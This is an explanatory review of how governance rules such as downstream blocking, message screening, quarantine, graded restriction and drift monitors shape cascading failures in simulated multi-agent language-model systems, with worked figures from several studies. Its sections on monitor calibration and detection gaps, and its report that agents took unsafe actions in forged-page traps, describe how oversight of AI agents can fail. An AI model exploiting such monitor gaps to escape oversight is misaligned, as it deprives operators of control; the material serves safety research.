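# How governance rules change cascade failures in simulated multi-agent systems

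## What a cascade is and how governance can change it

An AI agent is a program, often built on a large language model, that chooses and takes actions toward a goal. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages, use each other's outputs or share a resource. When one agent fails, the agents that depend on it may also fail, or may stop working because someone has halted the first one. A cascade is this chain of further failures and stoppages. Operators can try to limit cascades with governance rules, which the operators enforce from outside or the agents adopt collectively.

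Researchers study these rules mostly in simulations and controlled experiments, where a failure does no real harm and they can replay it under a different rule. Their results are hard to compare without a shared vocabulary, because one study may count agents that pass on an error while another counts agents that have stopped.

### Agents and their dependencies

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a report that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, prepared for the Australian government. It describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. The report treats any channel through which one agent affects another as a link. A link can be a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that two agents both read and edit.

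A dependency graph is a diagram of such links. An arrow from one agent to another means that the second uses the first one's output. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for managing AI agents at financial institutions, also draws an arrow when the second agent calls the first as a tool. The arrow points from the called agent to the caller because results flow in that direction. An agent's descendants are all the agents reachable from it by following one or more arrows.

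Some agents have far more descendants than others. In a common design, an orchestrator agent splits a job into sub-tasks, hands them to specialist agents and merges their results. The orchestrator is a hub, an agent through which many others communicate, so a bad decision it makes can affect every specialist at once.

### One failure under three rules

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), uses an invented case to show how a cascade unfolds. A manufacturer runs its supply chain with agents, three of which form a simple chain from A to B to C. Agent A forecasts demand, B orders raw materials and C plans production. Agent A is good at spotting seasonal trends, but it misreads a bar chart in a quarterly sales report and reads 10,500 units as 105,000. This is the seed failure, the error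 that starts the cascade.

Suppose first that no rule is in force. B calculates the materials needed for 105,000 units and places rush orders at premium prices. C rearranges the factory schedule, takes workers off other products and books overtime. Both agents respond sensibly to a wrong number. Contamination is the spread of a bad output to agents that rely on it, and here it reaches both B and C.

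A human buyer might well have questioned a tenfold jump in demand, but language-model agents, according to the 2025 report, typically accept another agent's output as a valid premise. The 2026 report cites some measured support for this from a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

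Now suppose the manufacturer has a halt rule. In the version that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose, each agent takes a behavioural test, and if an agent fails, the system blocks all of its descendants from running. Once A fails its test, B orders nothing and C plans nothing. The company buys no materials for units it cannot sell, but it also buys none for the products that A forecast correctly. B and C are in stoppage, the state in which an agent does no work because it, or an agent it depends on, has been halted. If the test misses A's trouble with charts, A passes and the outcome is the same as with no rule.

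Message screening works on a smaller unit, the single claim. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software layer between agents that splits every outgoing message into claims and compares each one with those it has confirmed. If a claim contradicts one of these, the software holds the message and returns the claim to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. In the factory, the software would return A's forecast for one product and accept its other forecasts. A would reread the chart and send 10,500, and B and C would start work a little late.

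Screening, too, works only if the software has something to check the claim against, such as a confirmed sales figure from the same quarter. Without that, the 105,000 is merely uncertain, and whether it goes through depends on how strict the operator has made the system.

### What to count

The usual measure of a cascade is its size, the number or share of agents affected after the seed failure. The counts below are for the three-agent chain and exclude A.

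| Rule | Contaminated agents | Stopped agents | Total | What the factory gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | A plan for ten times too many units |
| Halt everything downstream | 0 | 2 | 2 | No plan |
| Screening, error caught | 0 | 0 | 0 | A correct plan, somewhat late |
| Screening, error missed | 2 | 0 | 2 | A plan for ten times too many units |

The halt rule doesn't change the size of the cascade, but the affected agents stop working instead of becoming contaminated. Contaminated and stopped agents need separate counts because the total alone hides the drop in contamination, and the contamination count alone hides the stopped agents. Which outcome is worse depends on the agent's work. An idle factory planner causes a day's inconvenience, but an idle agent that monitors a power grid could be more dangerous than one working from a slightly wrong figure.

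Even within a single column, researchers must choose how to measure a cascade, including whether to count the seed. In the 17-agent simulation that Narayanan and Nagaraj ran, one agent fails, six are blocked and ten carry on, so the cascade has seven members with the seed and six without it. Xie and colleagues instead report coverage, the average probability across all agents, including the first, that an agent has adopted the false claim. In the factory with no rule, coverage climbs from one third to two thirds to one as the error moves down the chain. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a test suite that injects failures into multi-agent systems, uses its own measure, cascade radius, and compares it across routing policies, the rules that decide which agent handles which task.

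Xie and colleagues count an agent as contaminated when it adopts a false claim, meaning that its output logically implies the claim or that its conclusion or action would no longer hold without the claim. C's overtime bookings meet the second condition even if the schedule never mentions 105,000 units. Repeating a claim is not enough, so an agent that quotes the figure in order to reject it does not count.

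The position of the seed matters as much as the rule. If the seed is B instead of A, only C is exposed. If the seed is C, the cascade has size zero, although the factory still ends up with a bad plan. Agent counts should therefore be paired with a measure of the final product, such as safe completion, the share of runs that end in a usable result free of the seeded error. Xie and colleagues found that safe completion and contamination can diverge sharply. They tested AGrail, an existing guard that they adapted to check whole messages between agents. It kept the false claim out of the final product in 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs ended in safe completion. In most of the other runs, the guard prevented a wrong answer but left no usable one.

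A system can also discard correct work without a cascade. *OrchestraBench* cites an earlier result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. At least one agent had the right answer in 95.5% of cases, but the system as a whole gave it in only 87.4%. The system lost those roughly eight points when it combined the agents' answers, and counts of contaminated or stopped agents are not designed to detect that loss.

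### Who is in a position to impose a rule

The factory example assumes that one company can test A, halt B and C, and read every message between them. In 2025 the Gradient Institute called such a system "governed", meaning that a single organisation controls how all the agents are configured and deployed. The term refers only to this control, and governed systems still fail. That is why Reid and colleagues wrote their 2025 report about them, in which they summarise the problem as "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

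The 2026 report extends the analysis to systems where agents from several organisations interact. Reid and colleagues now distinguish three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as in the 2025 report. Under federated governance, several organisations place their agents in a shared environment and accept common rules. They either agree on these rules among themselves or take them from a mediator, such as an online marketplace. Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may deal with counterparties whose owners and aims nobody can determine in advance.

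An operator loses control as agent A moves through the tiers. If A belongs to an outside forecasting firm under a federated arrangement, the manufacturer can still halt B and C, but it cannot inspect or repair A. The common framework has to provide shared logs, common message formats and a way to pause the whole environment. Damage is also harder to undo, because once B has committed to an order with another company's agent, the manufacturer cannot cancel it alone and needs the other side's cooperation, a contract or the law. If A is an unknown agent on the open web, the manufacturer can restrict its own agents and treat whatever A sends as untrusted. Beyond that, it can only join voluntary standards and hope that enough others do the same.

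Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) commissioned the study. In its own summary, also titled *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the department writes that organisations have "progressively less control over the systems their agents are part of" as they move through the tiers. An organisation can move to another tier without noticing. For example, if a company builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system then includes an agent that the company does not govern.

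Simulations tend to fall at the easier end of this range because the researcher who wrote the environment can halt any agent at will, even when the agents have conflicting aims. In a market where a different firm controls each agent, there may be nobody who can carry out a halt rule that works in simulation.

### The families of rules

Six families of rules recur in the experiments:

- Blocking halts every agent downstream of a failed one.
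- Screening checks messages between agents and holds back or returns the bad ones.
- Freezing uses a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that halts an agent or a whole system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.
- Taxing and auditing put a charge on agents' transactions or inspect some of their actions at random.
- Retrying and reviewing repeat a failed step or give the result to another agent to check.
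- Collective law-making lets the agents propose rules and vote on them.

Real designs combine these. The screening software of Xie and colleagues limits how often a sender may retry, and after the last attempt a circuit breaker drops any claim that still contradicts the record. The 2026 Gradient Institute report also recommends related measures, including rollback, which returns a system to its last known good state, and recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that is shutting down instructs its sub-agents to shut down too.

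### Three kinds of study

The evidence on these rules comes from studies that have little in common beyond the word "simulation".

Some simulations only compute on a graph, with no language model running the agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj specify 17 agents in an imaginary bank and the arrows between them, mark one agent as failed and apply the blocking rule. They prove that the blocked agents are always exactly the descendants of the failed one, so the figure of six follows from the shape of their diagram. A study like this can show precisely what a rule implies, but not whether B would have noticed the error unaided.

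Other studies use scripted agents, whose behaviour the researchers write in advance. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses honest, opportunistic, deceptive and adversarial agents. One scenario has three honest agents, two opportunists, one deceiver and one adversary, which interact for 20 rounds of 15 steps each under a 10% transaction tax and a 25% chance of audit. Scripting lets the researchers raise the tax from zero to 30% while keeping everything else fixed, but the agents can respond to the tax only in ways that someone programmed. The same software can also run agents built on language models, so a study's title alone does not show whether a given result came from scripted agents or language models.

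The third kind runs live language models on an artificial task. Xie and colleagues ran models in six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems, gave them data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and planted a single false claim to measure how far it would spread. They measured the agents' gullibility instead of assuming it, though they still chose the error and the setting. The 2025 Gradient Institute report uses "simulation" only for something close to this, a virtual environment in which real agents act, and recommends it as the first of several stages of testing.

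Because live models' outputs vary randomly, the same agents with the same instructions may pass on an error in one run and catch it in the next. Researchers therefore have to repeat each experiment many times and report a rate. AGrail's 11% is such a rate, and it could change with a different model or task. In the simulated bank, six agents are blocked on every run as long as the diagram and the failed agent stay the same.

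## Blocking every agent downstream of a failure: a simulated bank with 17 agents

Banks keep inventories of the statistical models they use, such as credit scorecards, and record a risk rating and a validation status for each one. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose using this inventory to control AI agents. Software would update it whenever an agent's status changed, and only agents with the status "validated" could run. US supervisors have so far left banks to decide how to control such agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other agencies revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026), but generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance", according to a passage quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

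### The agents and their links

The simulated bank sorts its 17 agents into three tiers by a risk score. The score is 60% of the product of the harm an agent could do (1 to 10) and its autonomy (1 to 5), plus 40% of a figure for the tools it can use. AG-01, which directs trade execution, has the highest score at 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2. Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool figure at 20 so that a long list of harmless tools cannot push an agent into a higher tier. AG-17, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, therefore stays in the lowest tier.

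The table lists every agent and the agents whose output it uses. Each entry in the third column is one of the 15 arrows in the dependency graph. The last column comes from following those arrows by hand, not from the paper, and excludes the failed agent.

| Agent and its work | Tier | Uses output of | Status when AG-01 fails | Agents blocked if this one fails instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-01 trade execution | 1 | none | failed | 6 |
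| AG-02 credit decisions | 1 | none | working | 4 |
| AG-03 capital reporting | 1 | none | working | 3 |
| AG-04 portfolio risk | 1 | none | working | 4 |
| AG-05 position limits | 2 | AG-01 | blocked | 3 |
| AG-06 market data | 2 | AG-02 | working | 1 |
| AG-07 counterparty exposure | 2 | AG-01 | blocked | 1 |
| AG-08 collateral valuation | 2 | AG-02, AG-04 | working | 1 |
| AG-09 document classification | 2 | AG-03 | working | 2 |
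| AG-10 limit-breach alerts | 2 | AG-04, AG-05 | blocked | 1 |
| AG-11 data retrieval A | 3 | AG-05 | blocked | 0 |
| AG-12 data retrieval B | 3 | AG-06 | working | 0 |
| AG-13 reference data | 3 | AG-07 | blocked | 0 |
| AG-14 audit log reading | 3 | AG-08 | working | 0 |
| AG-15 report formatting | 3 | AG-09, AG-10 | blocked | 0 |
| AG-16 status dashboard | 3 | AG-09 | working | 0 |
| AG-17 document indexing | 3 | none | working | 0 |

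### The rule and the proof

An agent's ancestors are all the agents with a path of arrows leading to it. After the behavioural tests, the system goes through the agents in order, reaching each one only after its ancestors. It blocks any agent that passed its own test but has a failed or blocked ancestor.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also compute a severity score, which adds 15 points to an agent's risk score for each failed ancestor and 5 for each blocked one. They deliberately don't use this score to decide which agents to block. In their results, after AG-01 fails, the blocked AG-11 has a score of 23.2 and the healthy AG-02 has 33.8, so any cut-off low enough to block AG-11 would also block AG-02.

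They prove that the rule blocks an agent that passed its test exactly when one of its ancestors has failed. A failed ancestor is enough to trigger the rule, which proves one direction. The other direction follows by tracing a blocked agent's ancestors. Every blocked agent has a failed or blocked ancestor. If that ancestor is blocked, it has a failed or blocked ancestor of its own, and the search moves up to that one. The graph is finite and has no loops, so the search must end, and it can only end at a failed agent because a blocked agent always has another failed or blocked agent above it. That failed agent is also an ancestor of the agent where the search began.

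The blocked agents are the descendants of the failed ones, except for descendants that failed their own test, which are labeled as failed. Real agents often work in loops, for example when one revises its work after another comments on it. To handle loops, Narayanan and Nagaraj make a separate copy of each agent for every pass, up to a fixed maximum, so that the arrows only run forward in time.

### Why six blocked agents are not a discovery

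In the published run, the program forces AG-01 to fail its test and lets the other 16 pass. AG-05 and AG-07 use AG-01's output directly. AG-10 and AG-11 depend on AG-05, AG-13 depends on AG-07, and AG-15 depends on AG-10. That makes six blocked agents and leaves ten at work. (The paper's prose traces the block on AG-15 through a link from AG-09 to AG-10. Its table has no such link, and its severity scores agree with the table.)

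Anyone with the table and the rule can work out the same answer by hand. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge this, writing that their guarantee "holds by construction". The guarantee is useful to an operator who wants to know in advance what a halt will shut down. But the simulation, which uses no language model, includes no runs without the rule or with a different one, so it doesn't show how much contamination the rule prevents.

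The published case also blocks more agents than a failure anywhere else in this bank. A failure of AG-02 or AG-04 blocks four agents, AG-03 blocks three, and AG-17 blocks none. The last column of the table sums to 26, so a failure in a randomly chosen agent blocks 26/17, or about 1.5, others on average. These numbers depend on the bank's graph. In a chain of 17 agents, a failure at the top would block the other 16.

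The proof also covers only the links that the bank has registered. In the proposed system, developers declare these links in each agent's configuration files, and software reads them from there. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a framework in which a language model plans the graph. The paper lists both missing and unnecessary links among the possible planning errors.

 

In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, a check on each step's output is supposed to catch a missing link, but the bank has no such check. If its developers forgot to declare that AG-07 uses AG-01, AG-07 and AG-13 would keep working on bad trade data, and the system would block four agents instead of six. An unnecessary link from AG-01 to AG-06 would block two healthy agents.

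### The drift monitor's perfect score

The simulation also tests a monitor meant to detect changes in an agent's reasoning. An embedding model turns the agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The monitor averages the lists from a set of approved runs, does the same for the agent's latest 100 runs, and measures drift as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages. Zero drift means the averages point the same way. If drift passes a threshold, the agent gets a soft flag and a person reviews it. If drift passes 1.5 times the threshold, the agent gets a hard flag, and the system quarantines it and blocks its descendants.

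The monitor sorted all 17 agents correctly. The ten healthy ones had drift of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times their thresholds, and the other seven had 3.3 to 8.3 times. But the simulation contains no written reasoning. Narayanan and Nagaraj generated the numbers artificially and added a large shift for those seven agents, the failed one and the six blocked ones. The perfect score therefore shows only that the monitor can distinguish a large shift from none. The simulation didn't test whether agents downstream of a failure drift, or whether the monitor would catch a subtle change. In a real bank, a blocked agent wouldn't run, so it would produce no new reasoning to measure.

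A common way to calibrate the monitor sets its threshold too low. For a top-tier agent, the monitor compares the average over 500 approved runs with the average over 100 recent ones, and the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. The common method splits the approved runs in half and compares the halves, which gives 1/250 + 1/250, or only 0.008. In the simulation, about 90% of healthy top-tier agents exceeded the resulting threshold, which should have flagged 5% of them. Resampling with the correct sizes, 500 and 100, removed the problem.

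### What false alarms cost

Under a blocking rule, a false alarm stops the healthy agent that failed its test and every healthy agent downstream of it. Narayanan and Nagaraj do not report how often their behavioural test fails a healthy agent, so the 5% rate used here is an assumption, and the calculation is not theirs.

Suppose each of the 17 agents independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing its test in each round. This gives an average of 17 × 0.05 = 0.85 false alarms per round. An agent with *k* ancestors keeps working only if it and all its ancestors pass, which has probability 0.95 to the power *k* + 1. Five agents have no ancestors, four have one, five have two, two have three, and AG-15 has six. Adding up their chances of being idle gives an average of about 2.0 stopped agents per round, more than twice the number of false alarms. AG-15 is idle most often, in 30% of rounds, although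 it wrongly fails its own test in only 5%.

At a 1% error rate the same calculation gives 0.4 stopped agents, and at 10% it gives 3.8. The result also depends on whether the errors are independent. If one flaw in the test made all four top-tier agents fail together, 16 of the 17 agents would stop, leaving only the document indexer running. The calculation also leaves out real failures that the test misses.

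The soft flag partly solves this problem by leaving an agent's descendants running while a person reviews the flag. But a soft flag on a top-tier agent turns into a quarantine if nobody resolves it within two days, so a monitor that flagged 90% of healthy agents could still shut down much of the bank once reviewers fell behind. The proposal also suspends every agent that uses a language model when the provider releases a new version, until the agent passes its tests again. A bank that ran all its agents on one provider's model would have all of them suspended at once.

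### Blocking only when every input is bad

One way to reduce these drawbacks is to let an agent run as long as at least one of its inputs is sound. Apache Airflow, a program that schedules data-processing jobs, already offers this option. By default, an Airflow task runs only if all the tasks directly before it have succeeded, but Astronomer, which provides Airflow as a service, also lists a setting that requires only one success.

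When AG-01 fails in the bank, the looser rule blocks AG-05, AG-07, AG-11 and AG-13. AG-10 keeps running because AG-04 is healthy, and AG-15 keeps running because AG-09 is. The average number of blocked agents over all 17 possible failures falls by half, from 26/17 to 13/17. With 5% false alarms, the expected number of stopped agents falls from 2.0 to 1.5.

The drawback of the looser rule is that AG-10 and AG-15 now work on partly bad input. AG-10 sends alerts when the bank breaches its trading limits, and it would send them with no current figures from the agent that monitors those limits, or with old figures that AG-01's failure may already have corrupted. AG-15 would then format the result into a report. If AG-04 failed instead, the looser rule would block no agents, and the alerts would go out without a sound view of portfolio risk. Counting an agent's inputs is a poor way to decide whether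 to block it, because two inputs may be substitutes or may both be essential.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective way to repair an agent that has acted on a false memory. The method traces everything downstream of the memory, keeps the steps that have independent, trusted support, and reruns only the affected steps that matter for the answer. In the bank, AG-10 could keep an alert that AG-04's data was enough to support and withdraw the others. But the method repairs only the agent's records and memory, so it cannot undo a trade.

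### Halting only the agents that read the bad output

The descendant rule halts every agent that could have used a bad output, whether or not it did. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a system that records which agent has read which output, and compared it with several simpler rules, including the descendant rule. Their main comparison used scripted agents on a small computer network. In each of 54 runs per rule, they planted a fault in a workflow of seven agents and then raised a correct alarm. They counted a run as clean if no contaminated action reached a protected outside system after the alarm. They also measured how much of the healthy work at risk the agents finished without redoing it.

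| Rule | Clean runs out of 54 | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty agent's direct output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 12 | 100% |
| Halt the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Halt everything downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Quarantine the agents that read bad data | 54 | 83% |
| Cut selected permissions (the "optimized cut") | 54 | 100% |

The first three rules mostly acted too late, because other agents had already read the bad output when the alarm went off. The descendant rule, which halts everything downstream, worked every time but threw away most of the healthy work. The quarantine also worked every time and kept more than twice as much of that work. This is the best evidence so far that the descendant rule stops more agents than safety requires, at least where the operator can see which agents have read which outputs.

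The optimized cut looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates contaminated agents from protected actions, counting only restrictions that can take effect in time. In the main comparison, its advantage over the quarantine could have been due to chance. In a harder test, where contaminated agents kept spawning new tasks and acting on their own, the cut preserved 100% of healthy work, compared with 54% for the quarantine and about 25% for the downstream halt.

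The cut achieves this partly by leaving contaminated agents running and only stopping them from taking actions the operator has marked as protected. In a simulated smart-home service with a late alarm, it blocked every bad lamp command, but the assistant still gave users about 33 contaminated answers per run. A bank that used it would have to decide whether a misleading internal report counts as harm.

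Zhan and colleagues also ran live language models in a physical smart home with lamps and meeting rooms, where they corrupted one calendar entry and tried six arrangements of models. The model that read the entry accepted it in every run with a fault. This supports the descendant rule's assumption that an agent given a bad input will usually act on it. Both the quarantine and the cut stopped all wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alarm. When the fault was at the top of the tree, the quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the cut let the assistant answer five of them correctly.

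These results depend on an alarm that identifies the right source. When Zhan and colleagues reported only a symptom, their system ranked the symptom first and the true source second in all 36 runs. Acting on the top-ranked agent then failed in all nine runs of a workflow where the source had also fed other branches. The prototype also handles only about ten agents, fewer than the bank's 17. In a test with 63 agents, its central record lagged by almost a minute or more, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean.

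### Letting dependents retry or replan

An agent downstream of a failure can also retry or replan instead of stopping. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a dependency graph of the steps in a job and a log of completed steps. If a step fails, the system finds the steps downstream and tells the agents responsible to halt, retry or replan. It can also roll back the affected work. In the paper's example, one agent pulls live data into a shared dashboard while a second agent summarises it. If the data feed times out and nobody tells the second agent, it may publish a misleading summary. A warning lets it wait for the feed or find another source.

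This suits agents such as AG-10, which could replan without AG-04's data and mark its alerts as incomplete. The drawback is that the agent makes the decision and may judge badly. To replan, AG-10 must know which of its conclusions depend on the missing figures, which isn't necessary under the blocking rule.

Li and colleagues report large gains from SAFEFLOW, all in tests with live models. In 332 scenarios with traps such as forged web pages and deceptive pop-ups, ten models took unsafe actions 56% to 79% of the time without SAFEFLOW and never with it. In 25 scenarios where two to five agents competed for shared resources, the models succeeded in at most 5 without it and in 15 to 25 with it. But SAFEFLOW also labels data by trustworthiness, uses a separate model to verify changes to those labels, and uses locks to stop two agents from editing the same file at once. The traps mainly test the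 labels and the verifier, and Li and colleagues credit the locks and scheduling for the gains in the shared-resource tests. They did not separately test the step that tells dependents to halt, retry or replan, so its effect on cascades is unknown.

### Restricting agents by degrees

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), co-written by model-risk staff at Barclays, gives the example of a trading agent shut down halfway through a trade, which may leave the bank exposed to price moves it meant to hedge. Blocking an agent that oversees risk could leave a whole trading desk without supervision.

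The simulated bank has this problem because the six agents blocked after AG-01's failure include those that monitor position limits, calculate exposure to trading partners and send limit-breach alerts. The bank still has open positions when AG-01, the trading agent, stops, but the rule switches off much of the monitoring just after the failure.

MI9 replaces the single halt with four levels of restriction:

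1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person checks its high-risk decisions.
2. It may finish its current task but not start new plans or change its goals.
3. It loses access to some tools or gets read-only versions of them.
4. It runs in isolation, where its tools return realistic but simulated responses.

The system chooses a level based on the violation and the agent's risk tier, and reserves full shutdown for critical cases where milder measures have failed. In the bank, AG-10 could stay at the first level and keep sending alerts for a person to check, while AG-01 went into isolation.

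Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.8% of violations across 1,033 scenarios, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing monitoring tools. It blocked 58% of attempted violations while they were under way, compared with 12% and 2%. The evidence is limited because no agents actually ran. Language models wrote the scenarios and the records of what the agents did, and a language model also scored the results. Wang and colleagues say the system still needs validation in live use.

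Taken at face value, the two main figures show that detecting a violation is much easier than stopping it. They don't show whether four levels work better than one, because the study never compares graded restriction with a plain halt. The study also doesn't count the agents that stopped or the healthy work that was lost, so MI9 has no figure to compare with the 38% that survived a full downstream halt in the tests by Zhan and colleagues.

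## How one false claim spreads through a team of language models

The blocking rule treats every agent downstream of a failure as contaminated. Xie and colleagues planted false claims in teams of live language models and modeled the spread mathematically to find out how many downstream agents would actually pass on an error.

Xie and colleagues follow one false claim at a time. The claim may contradict the facts, or it may contradict or go beyond the evidence available to the agent, such as a log file. Coverage in round *t*, written S(t), is the average probability that an agent has adopted the claim. Because coverage can rise briefly and fall back, they call it "false consensus" only when coverage passes a chosen threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds.

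### The update rule

Let *s* be the probability that a particular agent has adopted the claim. An agent that has adopted the claim may drop it before the next round because it forgets it, corrects itself or checks a source. The recovery rate δ (delta) is the probability that this happens in one round, so the probability that the agent has the claim and keeps it into the next round is (1 − δ) × *s*.

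An agent that hasn't adopted the claim may also pick it up from an agent whose output it reads. The transmission probability β (beta) is the chance that one upstream agent that holds the claim passes it on in one round. If the upstream agent holds it with probability *s*₁, it passes the claim on with probability β*s*₁ and fails to do so with probability 1 − β*s*₁. Xie and colleagues assume that upstream agents act independently, so the chance that all of them fail is the product of the separate chances. The chance *f* that at least one succeeds is therefore

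*f* = 1 − (1 − β*s*₁)(1 − β*s*₂)…

with one bracket for each upstream agent. If β is 0.5 and an agent reads two others that both hold the claim, *f* is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Only an agent that hasn't yet adopted the claim can newly adopt it, so the full rule is

next *s* = (1 − δ)*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*

### When a small error grows

At the start of a cascade every probability is small. Then 1 − *s* is close to 1, and *f* is close to β times the sum of the upstream probabilities, which gives a simpler rule:

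next *s* ≈ (1 − δ)*s* + β × (sum of *s* over the upstream agents)

Whether these numbers grow depends partly on the communication graph. Xie and colleagues write the graph as a matrix A, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. They summarise it by its spectral radius ρ(A), the size of its largest eigenvalue. If every agent starts with the number 1 and at each step replaces its number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, the spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers grow per step in the long run.

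If five agents all read each other, every number quadruples at each step, so ρ(A) is 4. In a star, four workers exchange messages only with a hub. After one step the hub has 4 and each worker still has 1, and after two steps all five agents have 4. The numbers quadruple every two steps, so they double per step on average, and ρ(A) is 2.

The adoption probabilities therefore multiply by about (1 − δ) + βρ(A) per round. They grow if this factor is above 1, which means that

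βρ(A) > δ

When three agents all read each other, ρ(A) is 2. If each holds the claim with probability 1%, and β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, the probability in the next round is 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.1%, so the error grows by a tenth per round. If β is 0.1 instead, the probability in the next round is 0.9%, and the error eventually dies out.

Governance rules can also be classified by which term in the condition they change. Screening messages lowers β, correcting agents raises δ, and cutting links can lower ρ(A). *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the system is stable if the spectral radius of a matrix is below 1, but its matrix contains a separate influence for each pair of agents.

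### The fitted values

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each graph. They planted a random codeword instead of a false claim and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. Then they searched for the β and δ that best reproduced the rise in coverage. In the table, the columns that involve ρ(A) are calculated from their descriptions of the graphs.

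| Graph of five agents | ρ(A) | β | δ | βρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.47 | 82% |
| All agents read each other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The third row has a range because each of the four possible return links had a 30% chance of being in the graph.

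The curves fit well, with typical errors of about 3 to 7 percentage points, but each has two adjustable parameters and only four data points. A codeword is also easier to spread than a false claim because an agent has no reason to doubt it. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of attacks that used false instructions, the typical error rose to about 17 points.

The β values are hard to compare across graphs because the fitted model gives all five agents the same starting probability, equal to the first-round average, although in the experiment one agent started with the codeword. In a chain, that agent comes first and reads no other agent's messages, so its probability in the model can never rise above that average.

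### Why the one-way chain breaks the criterion

In the one-way chain βρ(A) is zero, which is less than δ, so a small error should shrink. Instead, the codeword reached 92% coverage.

The paper's appendix confirms that each agent in this chain passes its output only to the next one. If every agent starts with the number 1 again, the first agent's number drops to 0 because it reads no other agent's output. The second agent's number drops to 0 a step later, and after five steps all the numbers are 0. The numbers also all reach 0 in any other graph without a loop, including Narayanan and Nagaraj's 17-agent bank.

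The full update rule predicts the chain's result much better than the criterion does. If the first agent certainly holds the codeword and β and δ take their fitted values, the rule gives coverage of 38%, 57%, 75% and 93% over the next four rounds, close to the observed result. The criterion's prediction is wrong because it describes the long run. In the model, an error with no loop to renew it eventually fades, but at δ = 0.005 the first agent's probability of holding the codeword takes almost 140 rounds to halve, and the experiment lasted only five rounds.

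Xie and colleagues also define a risk ratio, βρ(A)/δ, which should exceed 1 when an error grows. For the star, the recovery rate δ is zero, so the ratio is undefined. For the fully connected team, the ratio is about 59, and a tiny change in δ would change it greatly. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the inequality instead when δ is close to zero. But if δ is exactly zero, the inequality holds for every graph with a loop and every β above zero, so it cannot distinguish a mild risk from a severe one.

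Their counting method may also have lowered δ. They recorded every agent as infected for the rest of a run once all of them were infected, so the data could not include any later recovery.

A cascade can stay small even when the result is positive. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks Xie and colleagues tested, βρ(A) still exceeded δ by 0.07 under the strictest message screening, yet final coverage was only 4%. The criterion can indicate whether a small error in a team with loops will tend to grow at first, but not how many agents it will reach before the work ends. They call it a "theoretical heuristic", not a calibrated predictor of risk.

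### Predicting spread without a threshold

Adding up an error's effects along every path to the final answer avoids the problem with chains. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run a workflow with and without an error and measure how much each agent's input and output change. They score several kinds of error separately, including false facts and invented content. To predict the effect on the final answer, they multiply the measured effects along each path and add the results. As in Narayanan and Nagaraj's proposal, they count each pass through a loop as a separate step, so the number of paths is finite.

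Yu and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen models in six workflows. It ranked the test conditions by how strongly errors spread, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between predicted and measured values. A regression that ignored the steps between the initial error and the final answer had a correlation of 0.47. The predicted values were less accurate than the ranking, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also needs data from the team being studied, and they recommend about 100 measurements per agent.

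*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) keeps a threshold for when an error spreads, but shows that we can learn little from it about a small team. Agents in the study can reject a claim before repeating it or correct themselves afterwards. The threshold applies to roughly how many other agents each infected agent infects early on. In theory, an error spreads widely when this number is above 1.

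Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations with 32 agents and no language model, and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents repeated the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when the threshold number was 0.64, 19.6% when it was 1.2 and 58.4% when it was 2.4. The outbreak rate did not jump abruptly at 1. When they held the threshold number at 1.2 and kept each sender's total communication fixed, the outbreak rate still varied from 16% to 28% depending on how many links each agent had.

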